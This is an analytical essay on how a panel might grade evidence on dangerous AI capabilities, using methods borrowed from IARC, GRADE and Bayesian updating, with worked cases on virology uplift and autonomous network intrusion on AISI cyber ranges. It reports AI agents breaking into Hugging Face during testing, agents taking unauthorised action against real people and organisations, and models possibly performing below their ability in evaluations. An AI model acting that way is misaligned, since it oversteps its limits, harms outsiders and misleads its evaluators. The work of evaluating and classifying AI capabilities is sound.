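GRADE requires reviewers to give a separate reason for each doubt, which is its great strength. Its category for mismatched evidence, indirectness, is especially useful for AI. *Reduction of leptin levels during acute exercise is dependent on fasting* explains that reviewers apply it when a study measures a substitute for the outcome they care about, as nearly all studies of dangerous capabilities do. As evidence that current AI helps novices produce a dangerous virus, Hong and colleagues' trial would start at high, lose at least one level because so few people finished, and lose another because it used a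 harmless virus and models from 2025. It would end up at low, and anyone who disagreed could point to the step they disputed.

GRADE's main failure for this purpose is that almost all the evidence would be rated near the bottom. The usual starting levels are for studies of people and don't cover benchmarks or experiments on a model's parameters. If those count as indirect evidence, a careful benchmark and a sloppy one may both be rated very low, and the panel couldn't use the rating to tell them apart.

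The scores are also less objective than they look, because reviewers set their own cut-offs. *Additional Effects of Manual Therapy to Exercise on Pain and Function* lowers the rating by two levels if studies with a high risk of bias supply more than half of the participants. *Smaller hamstrings autograft size after primary ACL reconstruction* lowers it only if more than three quarters of the studies have a high risk. If 70% of the studies had a high risk and supplied 70% of the participants, the first review would rate the evidence low and the second would rate it high, assuming the trials were randomised and had no other problems.

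A panel could still borrow GRADE's list of doubts for grading human trials, and leave the combining to the table.

### Likelihood ratios

Bayesian updating uses probabilities instead of grades. The panel starts with the odds that the model has the capability, and each result then raises or lowers them. *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026) derives the rule:

odds after the result = odds before the result × likelihood ratio

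The likelihood ratio is the chance of seeing the result if the model has the capability, divided by the chance of seeing it if the model doesn't. If the ratio is above 1, the result is evidence for the capability. If it is below 1, the result is evidence against it, and if it is 1, the result is not evidence either way.

This lets a panel work out what a test could show before anyone pays for it. Kaur, of the security company APIsec, considers a benchmark of 520 prompts on which a model produces no harmful output. That result divides the odds that the model produces harmful output on 1% of prompts rather than 0.5% by almost 14, but it divides the odds of a 0.1% rate rather than 0.05% by only 1.3.

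The calculation also shows why a high success rate doesn't by itself make a test informative. A team of expert testers might draw harmful output from 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. If the team fails with a model, the odds that it is dangerous drop to a ninth of their previous value. Kaur finds that the benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts to provide as much evidence about the rarer harm. But if the team could draw harmful output from 85% of safe models instead of 10%, its failure would reduce the odds by only a third.

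The method's main weakness is that a panel can multiply the likelihood ratios from several results only if the results are independent given the truth about the model. If two independent benchmarks each have a ratio of 4, together they multiply the odds by 16. But if the second benchmark reuses the first one's questions, it adds no evidence, and the odds should be multiplied only by 4.

*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes a partial remedy called tempering, which raises the combined ratio to a power below 1. A power of one half turns 16 back into 4. Forecasters can choose the power by tuning it on questions whose answers they later learn, but a panel on dangerous capabilities has hardly any settled cases to tune it on.

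*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) points out that a perfect Bayesian would reach the same conclusion whatever order the evidence arrived in, but that people often rely on rules of thumb. A panel could check whether order affects its judgment by giving half its members the evidence in reverse. If the two halves reach different odds, those odds are less meaningful than they appear.

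### Quantitative risk models

A quantitative risk model estimates how much harm to expect. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) proposes a six-step procedure for building one. Researchers choose attack scenarios, break each one into quantities they can estimate, and estimate those quantities for a world without AI. They then pick indicators of AI capability, such as benchmark scores, and ask experts how much an AI model with a given score would change each quantity. Finally, a computer simulation combines the estimates and their uncertainties.

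The basic calculation multiplies the number of attackers, their attempts per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success. In an invented example, 20 groups each make 5 attempts a year, with a 2% chance of success and $10 million of damage per success, so the expected damage is $20 million a year. If AI doubled both the attempts and the chance of success, the expected damage would rise to $80 million a year.

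The experts give ranges, discuss their reasoning and then revise their estimates. The simulation links the quantities in a Bayesian network, a diagram that shows which events depend on others. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), a companion paper, applies the method to AI-assisted cyberattacks.

A model like this can combine benchmarks, uplift trials and incident reports, and it shows which uncertain number matters most. Its builders can also test its predictions. If it forecasts ten times as much damage and actual damage doesn't increase, they know something is wrong. A forecast of "significantly more damage" is too vague to check this way. Regulators could also compare the results with limits in other industries, such as the American rule that the worst aircraft failures must happen less than once in a billion flight hours.

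But the numbers come largely from expert opinion, and there is little real data to test them against. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that two independent methods can agree and both be wrong. To test the estimates properly, they would like to register predictions before uplift trials and compare them with the results. They also warn that if evaluators failed to bring out a model's full ability, the error would lower every estimate and could outweigh all the other uncertainties. One model can also take experts up to a month of part-time work.

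The method also poses a problem for hazard classification because it measures risk, which can change even when the AI system's capabilities don't. A panel should give its classification to the people who build these risk models, and use only their estimates of how much AI changes the chance of success at each step.

### Counting the same evidence twice

IARC checks whether several publications describe the same group of people, so that it doesn't count the same study more than once. A panel on AI has to make a similar check both within and between streams of evidence.

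Zhang and colleagues' study shows why, because its participants answered questions from the Virology Capabilities Test and other SecureBio tests that also serve as proxy evaluations. One of its authors, Götting, is also first author of the virology test paper. This isn't improper, since the people who wrote the questions know them best. But if the answers had leaked into a model's training data, the model would score well from memory, and novices who copied its answers would score well too. A panel that filed the benchmark under proxies and the study under human trials would then see two streams of evidence agree, even though both results came from the same leak. Filing the question-based part of the study under proxies prevents this.

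Hong and colleagues' trial produced two kinds of evidence from the same 77 people. Their success rates are evidence about uplift, and their conversations with the models are mechanistic evidence. If those people were unusually bad at using AI, both kinds of evidence would understate what it can do.

When a benchmark and a trial share authors, a mistake about which step is hardest will probably affect both. Testing the same model in both is usually fine, and often necessary, because the claim is about that model. It becomes a problem when the model's behavior distorts the results, for example by performing below its ability.

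To catch double counting, the panel can list the models, tasks, participants, authors and funders behind each study. It then removes each shared item in turn, along with every result that depends on it, and reads the table again each time. If removing a single set of questions lowers the category from "probable" to "possible", the two streams were not independent, and the panel should count those results in only one of them.

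### Rules or probabilities

Cancer researchers have argued about this choice for decades. *Is There a Role for Qualitative Risk Assessment?* (Krause, Fox and Judson, 2013), a paper that dates from the 1990s, reports that several standard models for estimating the risk from small doses of a chemical fitted the same animal data, but their estimates differed by many orders of magnitude. A British government committee decided against using such estimates routinely, because nobody had validated the models and the answer depended heavily on which one the analyst chose.

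That is a good argument for fixed rules in AI, where the data are even thinner. An expert asked for the probability that a model can help someone design a new pathogen may say 5% and be unable to explain why it isn't 1% or 20%. With fixed rules, the panel doesn't need a probability that nobody can justify. Developers also know in advance what evidence would change the verdict, and outsiders can check whether the panel followed the rules.

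Supporters of probabilities can reply that the rules only hide the guesswork, because a panel that excludes bias "with reasonable confidence" has judged a probability without writing it down. The rules also discard information. In the table above, limited evidence in all three streams leads to "possible", and so does limited evidence from trials alone, although the first case is clearly stronger. A probability could reflect the difference. The stopping rule for clearing a model also requires a probability, which the word "possible" doesn't provide.

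Fixed rules seem better for the published category, because it has to mean the same thing from one panel to the next. Probabilities are better for deciding on safeguards, and they are a useful check on the rules. Before anyone looks up the result in the table, each panel member could privately write down how likely the claim is to be true. Broad probability bands would be enough, in line with Wisakanto and colleagues' advice for risks with little history.

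If the table then gives "possible" but most members chose "above 90%", the members should either explain in writing why they are departing from the table or reconsider their confidence. The panel should publish the spread of answers as well as the average, because if half the members say 2% and half say 80%, the average of 41% doesn't match what anyone on the panel believes.

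## Two worked classifications

Suppose a panel met in December 2026 to classify two capabilities that researchers have tested unusually well: helping novices with laboratory virology, and taking over a company's computer network without human help. The classifications below are illustrations, not official findings, and a real panel with access to confidential records might well reach different ones.

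### Laboratory help from the models of mid-2025

The claim is that novices using the leading AI models of mid-2025 are at least twice as likely as similar novices with only the internet to complete Active Site's core laboratory tasks within eight weeks. The tasks end with producing a harmless virus. If the same skills worked on a dangerous virus, thousands of people could die, so the hazard level is severe.

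The proxy evidence is limited. By mid-2025, models had done very well on written tests, and so had the novices who used them in Zhang and colleagues' study. Refusals probably didn't hinder those novices much, since 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information. But SecureBio was involved in most of these tests, and nobody has shown that using higher-scoring models helps novices do better in the laboratory.

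The mechanistic evidence is also limited, because no experiment has shown that better advice would have led to more success. Hong and colleagues also asked participants how useful AI was. Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. These are only beliefs, but the decline among participants with AI fits the bad advice in their conversations with the models.

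The trial evidence is harder to grade. Active Site's trial was well designed, and AI users got further with most of the tasks, which supports "limited". But very few people finished the core tasks, which supports "inadequate". The right grade probably depends on how large an effect is being claimed. "Limited" seems right for a claim that AI helps at all, but "inadequate" is better for a claim that it doubles success, because even the trial's most favourable overall estimates are improvements of about 1.3 or 1.4 times.

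With limited mechanistic evidence, the table for combining streams gives these results:

| Trial evidence | If the proxy evidence is limited | If the proxy evidence is sufficient |
|---|---|---|
| Limited | Possible | Probable (like IARC's Group 2A) |
| Inadequate | Possible | Possible (like Group 2B) |

The proxy evidence here would probably be sufficient under IARC's looser standard, which does not require proof that animal results carry over to people. The verdict would then depend entirely on whether the panel graded the trial "limited" or "inadequate". Under the AI table's stricter standard, the verdict is "possible" with either grade. A panel should publish its grades along with its verdict, since two panels could agree about every study and still differ by a category because of one word in their grades.

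The panel should also check for double counting, because Active Site's trial supplied both the success rates and the conversations. Without that trial, the panel would have little beyond limited proxy evidence, which the table lists as "not classifiable". The study of virus-recovery plans that CSIS cites could keep the claim at "possible" if it used a model similar enough to the ones in the claim.

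### What nine successes can show

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it. A panel can use a likelihood ratio to work out how far this result should change its view.

Take the nine successes as given, and ask how many of them should belong to people with AI. If AI multiplies the success rate by r, the chance that any one success belongs to the AI group is roughly

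q = 77r / (77r + 76)

The chance that exactly four of the nine do is then

126 × q⁴ × (1 − q)⁵

where 126 is the number of ways to choose four people out of nine.

| Effect of AI | q | Chance of this result | How strongly the result favours no effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (r = 1) | 77/153 = 0.503 | 24.4% | |
| Doubles the success rate (r = 2) | 154/230 = 0.670 | 10.0% | 2.45 to 1 |
| Triples the success rate (r = 3) | 231/307 = 0.752 | 3.8% | 6.5 to 1 |

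The result therefore favours no effect over a doubling by about 2.5 to 1, and over a tripling by about 6.5 to 1. The formula for q is an approximation that works well when success is rare. An exact calculation for a doubling or tripling of the odds, rather than the rate, gives 2.4 to 1 and 6.1 to 1.

This is weak evidence against a doubling. Someone who initially thought no effect and a doubling were equally likely should still give the doubling a 29% chance. If one of the nine successes had come from the other group, making it five with AI and four without, the ratio favouring no effect would have fallen from 2.45 to about 1.2. Nine successes are even less useful for detecting a modest effect, since they favour no effect over a 40% improvement by only about 1.4 to 1.

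Hong and colleagues' pooled analysis of all five tasks suggests the opposite effect. It estimates that AI multiplies the success rate on the core tasks by 1.32 (95% interval 0.69 to 2.35), with a 78% probability that AI helps.

Much of the difference comes from cell culture, where 53 people succeeded with AI and 42 without it, a total of 95 successes instead of nine. The success rate without AI was already 55%, so it couldn't double, but the odds could. A similar calculation for cell culture favours a doubling of the odds over no effect by about 4 to 1. In the pooled analysis, the cell culture results raise the estimate for the whole sequence.

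Whether the panel should use the pooled estimate depends on how alike the tasks are. If AI helps people in much the same way throughout, ignoring 95 successes would discard useful evidence. But AI users did slightly worse than the others at assembling DNA, and a novice who can grow cells but can't assemble DNA hasn't completed the sequence. The nine successes are more relevant to the claim as worded, while the pooled estimate is better for the broader question of whether AI helps at all in a laboratory. The panel shouldn't multiply the two ratios together, because they come from the same people and cell culture is part of the core sequence.

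### Attacks on simulated networks

The other claim is that an AI agent with access to a company's network can take control of it without human help. The panel can therefore use the shorter table for systems that act alone. For one small company, the hazard is probably limited to stolen data and a large bill. The hazard would be much worse if the same agent could attack a hospital, or thousands of companies at once.

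The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built for practising attacks. One range, "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines, and a full attack takes 32 steps. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it.

Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in three of ten attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from April 2026. Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished it in six of ten attempts. That version also completed "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack on an industrial control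 system, which no model had done before.

AISI then built harder ranges. On 1 December, AISI reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that the two OpenAI models had solved its hardest range in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Mathur gives the number of runs in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

| Model | Range | Successes | 95% confidence interval for the success rate |
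|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version, May | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version, May | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| GPT-5.5, May | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| GPT-6 Astra, December | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 | 72% to 100% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, December | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 74% to 100% |

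The lower end of each interval is the success rate at which a result this good or better would happen only 2.5% of the time. For three successes in ten, that rate is about 6.7%. For twelve out of twelve, it is easy to work out by hand:

p¹² = 0.025

p = 0.025^(1/12) = 0.735

The upper end is the rate at which a result this bad or worse would happen 2.5% of the time.

One success is enough to show that a model can do the task in the test. A model can't get through 32 linked steps by lucky guessing, so Mythos Preview's first finished run showed that it could take over that network. That run was very weak evidence of how often it would succeed. If only one attempt in ten had succeeded, the confidence interval for its success rate would have run from 0.3% to 45%.

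The intervals also show that ten attempts are too few to measure progress reliably. If both versions of Mythos Preview had the same true success rate, a gap at least as large as the one between three successes and six would occur about 37% of the time. The newer version's success on Cooling Tower is better evidence that it had improved.

All of these rates depend on how much computing the testers allow. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, AISI's paper on its first two ranges, compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Each time the testers multiplied the computing by a fixed factor, the models completed roughly the same number of additional steps, with no sign of levelling off. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on Zero Energy are therefore weak evidence that it couldn't succeed with more computing.

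A panel should also ask whether the testers reset the network between runs. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* reports that one AI model took advantage of progress a different model had already made on the same target. This behaviour matters because an attacker could do the same, but it would inflate a score meant to measure one model's ability.

### What the ranges leave out

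The Last Ones is an easy target because it has no defenders or defensive software, and a model isn't penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded in April that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access, but AISI couldn't say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended one.

Zero Energy is closer to a real company. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes separate corporate, management and research networks, encrypted or signed internal traffic, and software that watches each machine for attacks. The designers hadn't planted a route to the target, so the models had to find one by forming hypotheses, testing them and building their own tools, which they hadn't done on AISI's earlier ranges. This is useful mechanistic evidence because it shows that the models weren't just following a planted route.

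But nobody was monitoring the simulated network. A real company might have staff who notice a strange login and disconnect the machine, and they would have plenty of time to do so, because GPT-6 Astra's typical run took 42.6 hours. AISI also had to turn off a Windows security feature that didn't work properly in the simulation, and the software lacked the latest security updates.

A mistake in the network's setup also helped the models. They were supposed to break in from outside, but they could reach internal systems from the start, although they still had no passwords. The result therefore supports a claim about an attacker who can already reach internal systems, but it isn't evidence that the models could have broken in from outside by themselves.

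Other differences could make a real network easier to attack. Zero Energy has no old, forgotten machines and no employees who click on the wrong link. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said Zero Energy may be more secure than many real company networks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. He thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could take over some British companies' networks unaided. He also warned against treating the test as proof that AI can reliably beat any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team.

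In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model scored 100% on individual network attack tasks, compared with 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and could consistently find and exploit serious flaws across a range of targets. Its success didn't extend to fully hardened targets. This is compatible with AISI's result because "hardened" can mean anything from good settings to a network with every available defence. Astra also scored only 52% on avoiding detection, barely above Sol's 51%. AISI's range had no security team, so AISI couldn't test whether this weakness would have stopped an attack.

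The evidence is also limited to one network, because all twelve successes were on Zero Energy, and more runs there can't change that. The interval of 74% to 100% estimates how often GPT-6.2 Astra would beat Zero Energy, not how many companies it could beat.

### What real intrusions add

In July 2026, AI agents being tested at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, and agents in a separate test at AISI took unauthorised action against real people and organisations.

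For the models involved, the break-in to Hugging Face's network is better evidence of the capability than any number of runs on a cyber range, because nobody designed that network to suit an AI model.

It's much less useful for estimating a success rate, because a panel would need to know how many real systems the agents tried and failed to enter. The panel also can't simply add it to the evidence about Astra, because OpenAI says Astra wasn't involved. Astra could probably do something similar, but this is inferred from its better test scores.

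The AISI incident is mainly evidence about what models tend to do. AISI's *Incident Report* says that agents took unauthorised action in 10 of 122 runs of one challenge. The runs involved several models, so the overall rate of about 8% may not be the rate for any one of them. An attempted attack is evidence of capability only if it succeeds.

Attacks by criminals are a different kind of evidence. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reports that the NCSC received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined. But IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* cites the NCSC as saying that the attackers exploited weaknesses that weren't new, and that AI gave them no abilities that ordinary attackers lacked. It made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. These reports are very important to a risk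 assessment, but they don't establish that a model can act alone, because people were directing the attacks.

### Classifying the network attacks

The evidence doesn't support one verdict for every kind of network, so the panel should split the claim. For GPT-6 Astra, with its safeguards off and some access to the network already, the results might look like this:

| Kind of network | Proxy evidence | Category |
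|---|---|---|
| Small and weakly defended | Sufficient: AISI and Irregular tested the skills separately, and AISI's task was harder than the one in the claim | Established |
| Hardened, but with nobody responding to alarms | Limited: AISI's result comes from one network, and Irregular found no success against fully hardened targets | Possible |
| Hardened, with a security team responding | Inadequate: neither team reported a test of this | Not classifiable |

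The mechanistic evidence is limited in all three rows, because AISI observed how the models worked but nobody has confirmed the explanation by experiment.

The verdict is only "possible", even though Astra beat Zero Energy in all 11 completed runs, because one network built by one team can't establish whether Zero Energy represents hardened networks in general. OpenAI's decision to classify Astra as Critical in cybersecurity might support a stronger verdict, but the panel would need to see the company's test records before counting them as evidence.

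The same rules would have been slow to classify Mythos Preview. In April, AISI's results alone would have counted as limited evidence, even for weakly defended networks, because no independent team had confirmed them with its own test. The table would have rated the attack "possible" even though AISI had already watched the model complete it three times. The panel could have made and explained an exception, since the model had done almost exactly what the claim described. A better option would have been to ask another institute to run the same version of the model on its own range, which might have taken only a few weeks.

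### What would change the verdicts

In the laboratory case, if the panel grades the trial as inadequate for a doubling, the classification depends on the proxy evaluations and the conversations together, and neither would be enough alone. In the network case, the classification depends almost entirely on the proxy evaluations.

The most useful study for the laboratory claim would be a larger trial that gave some novices a mid-2025 model, others a newer and higher-scoring one, and the rest only the internet. If AI doubled the success rate, the trial evidence would improve. If the newer model also helped more than the older one, researchers would have the link between test scores and real success that the proxy evidence lacks. Limited trial evidence and sufficient proxy evidence would together raise the verdict to "probable", and a second clear trial could raise it to "established".

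The most useful study for the network claim would test models against people or software actively defending the network. RAND's researchers also want evaluations to include active defenders. AISI plans to strengthen the isolation of Zero Energy's networks and test models from two starting points, one outside and one inside. Those changes should show whether models can get in without the accidental advantage, but the panel would still need a test with a security team to classify the hardest version of the claim.

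Several teams should build their own defended networks, because more runs on Zero Energy would add very little. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run cost $168, so a hundred runs at that price would cost about $17,000. Most of the money would go to building realistic networks and paying people to defend them.

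## Moving a capability between categories

A larger laboratory trial could raise the verdict on novices and mid-2025 models from "possible" to "probable". The published category could also rise without such a trial if the panel moved on to a newer model or reworded the claim so that a smaller effect was enough. Readers who see only the new category can't tell which of these changes raised it.

### New evidence, new models and new definitions

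New evidence changes what people know about a model, not the model itself. When a developer releases a new model, the old evidence may no longer apply. A new definition changes only the panel's boundary between categories.

Suppose a panel publishes four verdicts in a year on whether a developer's leading model helps novices make a virus:

| Month | Category | What had happened |
|---|---|---|
| January | Possible | The panel reviewed model A for the first time |
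| April | Probable | A new trial of model A found a clear effect |
| July | Possible | Model B, built in a different way, replaced model A, and few people had tested it |
| October | Probable | The panel lowered the minimum effect in its claim from a tripling to a doubling |

Nobody had shown that any model was less capable than the one before, and model B may be much more dangerous than model A. Someone who reads only the first two columns might conclude, without evidence, that the danger rose in spring, fell in summer and rose again in autumn.

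To avoid this, the panel should keep a separate entry for each model and each version of the claim. Only new evidence, or the correction of a mistake, should change an existing entry. When the panel rewords a claim, it should judge the models in use under both wordings for a while. In October, it would list model B as "possible" for a tripling and "probable" for a doubling, so readers could see that the ratings differ because of the wording.

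IARC's list of human carcinogens gives the volume and year of each agent's evaluation, sometimes with a note on what changed its group. IARC's earliest volumes explained less. *Evolution of the IARC Monographs Preamble* (Saracci and Schubauer-Berigan) gives the example of lead. The first volume, in 1972, reported no evidence that lead salts cause cancer in people but didn't indicate how the experts had reached that conclusion, so a later reader couldn't tell whether they had found good negative studies or hardly any studies at all.

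### How IARC's rules changed

IARC introduced its groups in 1979, and at first only sufficient evidence from people could put an agent in Group 1. Samet and colleagues recount that from 1982, experts could raise an agent's evaluation if short-term tests showed that it damages genes. *Health effects research and regulation of diesel exhaust* reports that experts also began using other mechanistic evidence case by case, mainly to raise evaluations.

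IARC (1991) adopted a Working Group's criteria for moving agents in both directions. An agent could now reach Group 1 through animal evidence and strong mechanistic evidence from exposed people. It could also drop to Group 3 if its animal tumours came from a mechanism that doesn't operate in people.

The word "upgrade" is confusing in the history of IARC's classifications. Until 2019, IARC assigned an agent to a preliminary group based on evidence from people and animals, and could then raise or lower it during the same meeting based on mechanistic evidence. An agent could therefore be "upgraded" at its first evaluation, without ever having had a lower published classification. IARC's *Report of the Advisory Group to Recommend an Update to the Preamble* (2019) recommended integrating all three kinds of evidence instead. A panel on AI should use "upgrade" only for a change from one published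 category to a higher one.

### Three agents that moved

Ethylene oxide is a gas that hospitals use to sterilise instruments. IARC put it in Group 2A in 1987 and in Group 1 in 1994. IARC rated the evidence of cancer in people as "limited" both times. In the largest study of sterilisation workers, deaths from cancers of the blood and lymph system were slightly higher than expected overall, but rose with exposure.

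The decisive evidence came from the workers' blood cells. IARC's *Ethylene Oxide* (1994) reports that 11 of 14 studies found damaged chromosomes, and that 20 of 23 found a related sign of genetic damage. Workers with higher and longer exposure generally had more damage. But under the 1987 rules, even this evidence couldn't have put the gas in Group 1, so the move also depended on the new definition from 1991. Dioxin (TCDD) reached Group 1 by the same route in 1997, according to *Conducting evaluations of evidence that are transparent, timely*.

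*Lack of Genotoxic and Carcinogenic Potential for Nonsugar Sweeteners* notes that saccharin, an artificial sweetener, was originally in Group 2B because sodium saccharin caused bladder tumours in rats. In 1999, IARC moved it down to Group 3, although it still considered the animal evidence sufficient. By then, researchers had worked out that high doses made a solid containing calcium phosphate form in the rats' urine. This solid damaged the bladder lining, and the cells multiplied to repair it.

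IARC's *Saccharin and Its Salts* (1999) explains that the solid develops only with a combination of acidity, protein, calcium phosphate and concentration that seems unique to rat urine. Mice, hamsters and guinea pigs didn't show the same cell growth at doses that caused it in rats. This explanation removed the main reason for suspicion, but it didn't show that saccharin was safe. The evidence from people was still inadequate, so IARC reclassified saccharin as "not classifiable".

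IARC also put the weedkiller atrazine in Group 3 in 1998, in the same volume as saccharin (IARC, 2025). In November 2025, a new Working Group moved it to Group 2A. *Carcinogenicity of atrazine, alachlor, and vinclozolin* (2025) lists the evidence as limited in people, sufficient in animals and strong on mechanisms.

| Agent | Change | Years since the previous verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
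| Ethylene oxide | 2A to 1, in 1994 | 7 | Genetic damage in exposed workers, and a new rule that let it count |
| Saccharin | 2B to 3, in 1999 | 12 | Strong evidence that the rat mechanism doesn't operate in people |
| Atrazine | 3 to 2A, in 2025 | 27 | Evidence in all three streams |

IARC reviewed ethylene oxide in 1976, 1984, 1987, 1994 and 2007, an average of almost eight years apart, according to its *Chemical Agents and Related Occupations* (2012). The gas didn't change, so a slow review delayed the answer without making it irrelevant. An AI model reviewed after eight years would probably no longer be in use.

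### Changes of level at OpenAI and Anthropic

AI developers have changed their levels much faster, usually because they had built a new model.

| Date | Model | Announcement | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 | ASL-3 safeguards, as a precaution | New model |
| July 2025 | OpenAI's ChatGPT agent | High in biology, as a precaution | New model |
| February 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex | High in cybersecurity, as a precaution | New model |
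| 7 August 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | "Cannot rule out" Critical in cybersecurity | New model |
| 1 September 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | Critical in cybersecurity | New evidence about the same model |
| Autumn 2026 | Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 | CB-1, but not CB-2 | New model, judged after a change of definition |

Anthropic applied AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of safeguards in its policy, to Claude Opus 4 before it had determined whether the model had crossed the threshold for helping novices with weapons. Its trials had found that the model gave notable help, and Anthropic could no longer rule out that the threshold had been crossed, as it had for earlier models. OpenAI gave a similar reason for its two High designations. It had no definitive evidence that either model had reached High, but treated both as if they had.

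OpenAI's earlier biology verdicts show how a new definition can obscure the record. METR reports that OpenAI had rated its earlier models o1-preview and o1-mini as "medium" risk because they could help experts plan the production of known biological threats. OpenAI then described models like deep research, its tool for writing research reports, as "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices. Version 2 of its framework has only High and Critical levels, so later verdicts no longer use "medium", and someone comparing the lists might wrongly think that OpenAI had cleared those models.

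The change for Astra is the clearest case because the model and the published definition stayed the same. OpenAI ran more evaluations and went from "cannot rule out" to a positive finding in 25 days. Outsiders can't fully check that finding without the test records, but they can tell that the change came from new evidence.

Claude Opus 5.5 is harder to compare with its predecessors. METR quotes version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, in which the upper threshold concerned substantial help for the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states. Anthropic has since reworded the threshold twice, most recently in May 2026, so a model that falls short of CB-2 today might have met an older wording. Anthropic could settle this by publishing whether Opus 5.5 meets each of the three wordings.

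The finding that Opus 5.5 hasn't reached CB-2 is also only as good as the search for that capability.

No developer appears to have publicly lowered the level of a model it had already classified. The closest case involves two different models, with Anthropic judging Claude Opus 5 less capable of helping with novel weapons than the older Mythos 5. The new safety reviews OpenAI announced in November 2026 did not include new levels, and the September decision on Astra seems to be the latest change to the level of an already classified model.

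### When to reopen a verdict

METR found that nine of the twelve published safety policies specify when or how often to evaluate models, typically during training and before and after release. A panel should also reconsider a verdict when the evidence changes, even if the developer has no release planned.

IARC re-evaluates an agent when "significant new data" become available. A panel classifying AI capabilities could decide what is significant by an almost mechanical rule. Its staff would take a new result at face value, work out what grade the evidence stream would then receive, and look up the category in the table. The panel would meet only if the category changed. Another good score on a benchmark the model has already passed wouldn't trigger a review. A large trial in which novices with AI did twice as well as those without it would trigger one, as would the discovery that a benchmark's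 answers had leaked.

This test could miss a slow accumulation of results, none of which changes a grade by itself. Götting also warns in his article for SecureBio that a model's real-world usefulness can jump suddenly once it becomes good enough, citing coding agents, which spread very quickly once they could do many real tasks. A panel should therefore also review every severe or extreme hazard on a fixed date, perhaps every six months. If a developer gives a model important new tools, such as control of laboratory equipment, the panel should treat the result as a new AI system.

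### Moving up

Moving a capability up should require only that the evidence meet the table's standard for the higher category. A stricter rule would put two models with identical evidence in different categories just because the panel had reviewed one of them before. Atrazine's years in Group 3 didn't count against the new evidence, because Group 3 had never meant that atrazine was safe.

The panel also shouldn't require a capability to move up one category at a time. If an AI agent breaks into a real company's network without human help, and investigators document how it did so, the panel can move the capability straight from "not classifiable" to "established".

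A change of definition needs more care. If a panel lowers the minimum effect in its claim, dozens of models may move to a higher category at once. The panel should publish these moves together, explain that the new wording caused them, and leave the old entries in place.

### Moving down

Suppose a panel thinks there is a 90% chance that a model can do something dangerous, largely because of one impressive test. As in the stopping rule for negative results, each further round of testing that finds nothing halves the odds. The odds start at 9 to 1, and the panel wants the probability below 1% before it clears the model:

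9 / 2ⁿ < 1/99

2ⁿ > 891

n = 10

That takes ten clean rounds, compared with five for a model that starts at 20%. Suppose someone shows that the impressive result came from leaked answers, and that the panel would have started at 20% without it. Discarding the result cuts the odds from 9 to 0.25, a factor of 36, which is slightly more than five clean rounds would cut them.

The best way to move a capability to a lower hazard category is usually to explain the evidence that put it where it is. The Working Group moved saccharin down because it had a detailed explanation of the rat tumours, with reasons why the same thing wouldn't happen in people, not because negative studies in mice outweighed the positive ones in rats.

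A panel considering a downgrade should list the results that keep the capability in its current category. For each, it needs evidence that the result was misleading or that better studies outweigh it. It should also look for other explanations for the result. *Use of mechanistic data in IARC evaluations* (Cogliano, Baan and colleagues, 2008) warns that an agent may cause tumours through several mechanisms, so ruling one out may not be enough. Similarly, a model may have memorised some answers and worked out the rest. A team independent of the developer should confirm the panel's explanation, because the developer benefits if the panel accepts it.

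Later failures don't disprove a capability that a model has already demonstrated. If a model takes over a test network in three of ten runs and then fails in the next twenty, it has still succeeded in three of thirty. The failures only lower the estimate of how often it succeeds.

Uplift trials are different, because a small trial can show a large effect by luck. Suppose 12 of 40 novices succeed with a model and 4 of 40 without it, so AI seems to triple the success rate. A later trial with the same model and design has 24 successes out of 200 with AI and 20 out of 200 without. Combined, the success rates are 36 out of 240 (15%) with AI and 24 out of 240 (10%) without. The estimate has fallen from a tripling to a 50% increase, so a claim that AI doubles the success rate now has weaker support.

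After discounting the old evidence, the panel reads the table again. The resulting category will often be "possible" or "not classifiable". Moving the capability to "probably absent" requires the same thorough search as any other negative finding, because showing that a test was flawed doesn't show that the model would fail a better one. If the panel misread the table the first time, it should correct the category at once, whether the correction raises or lowers it.

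### When a provisional classification ends

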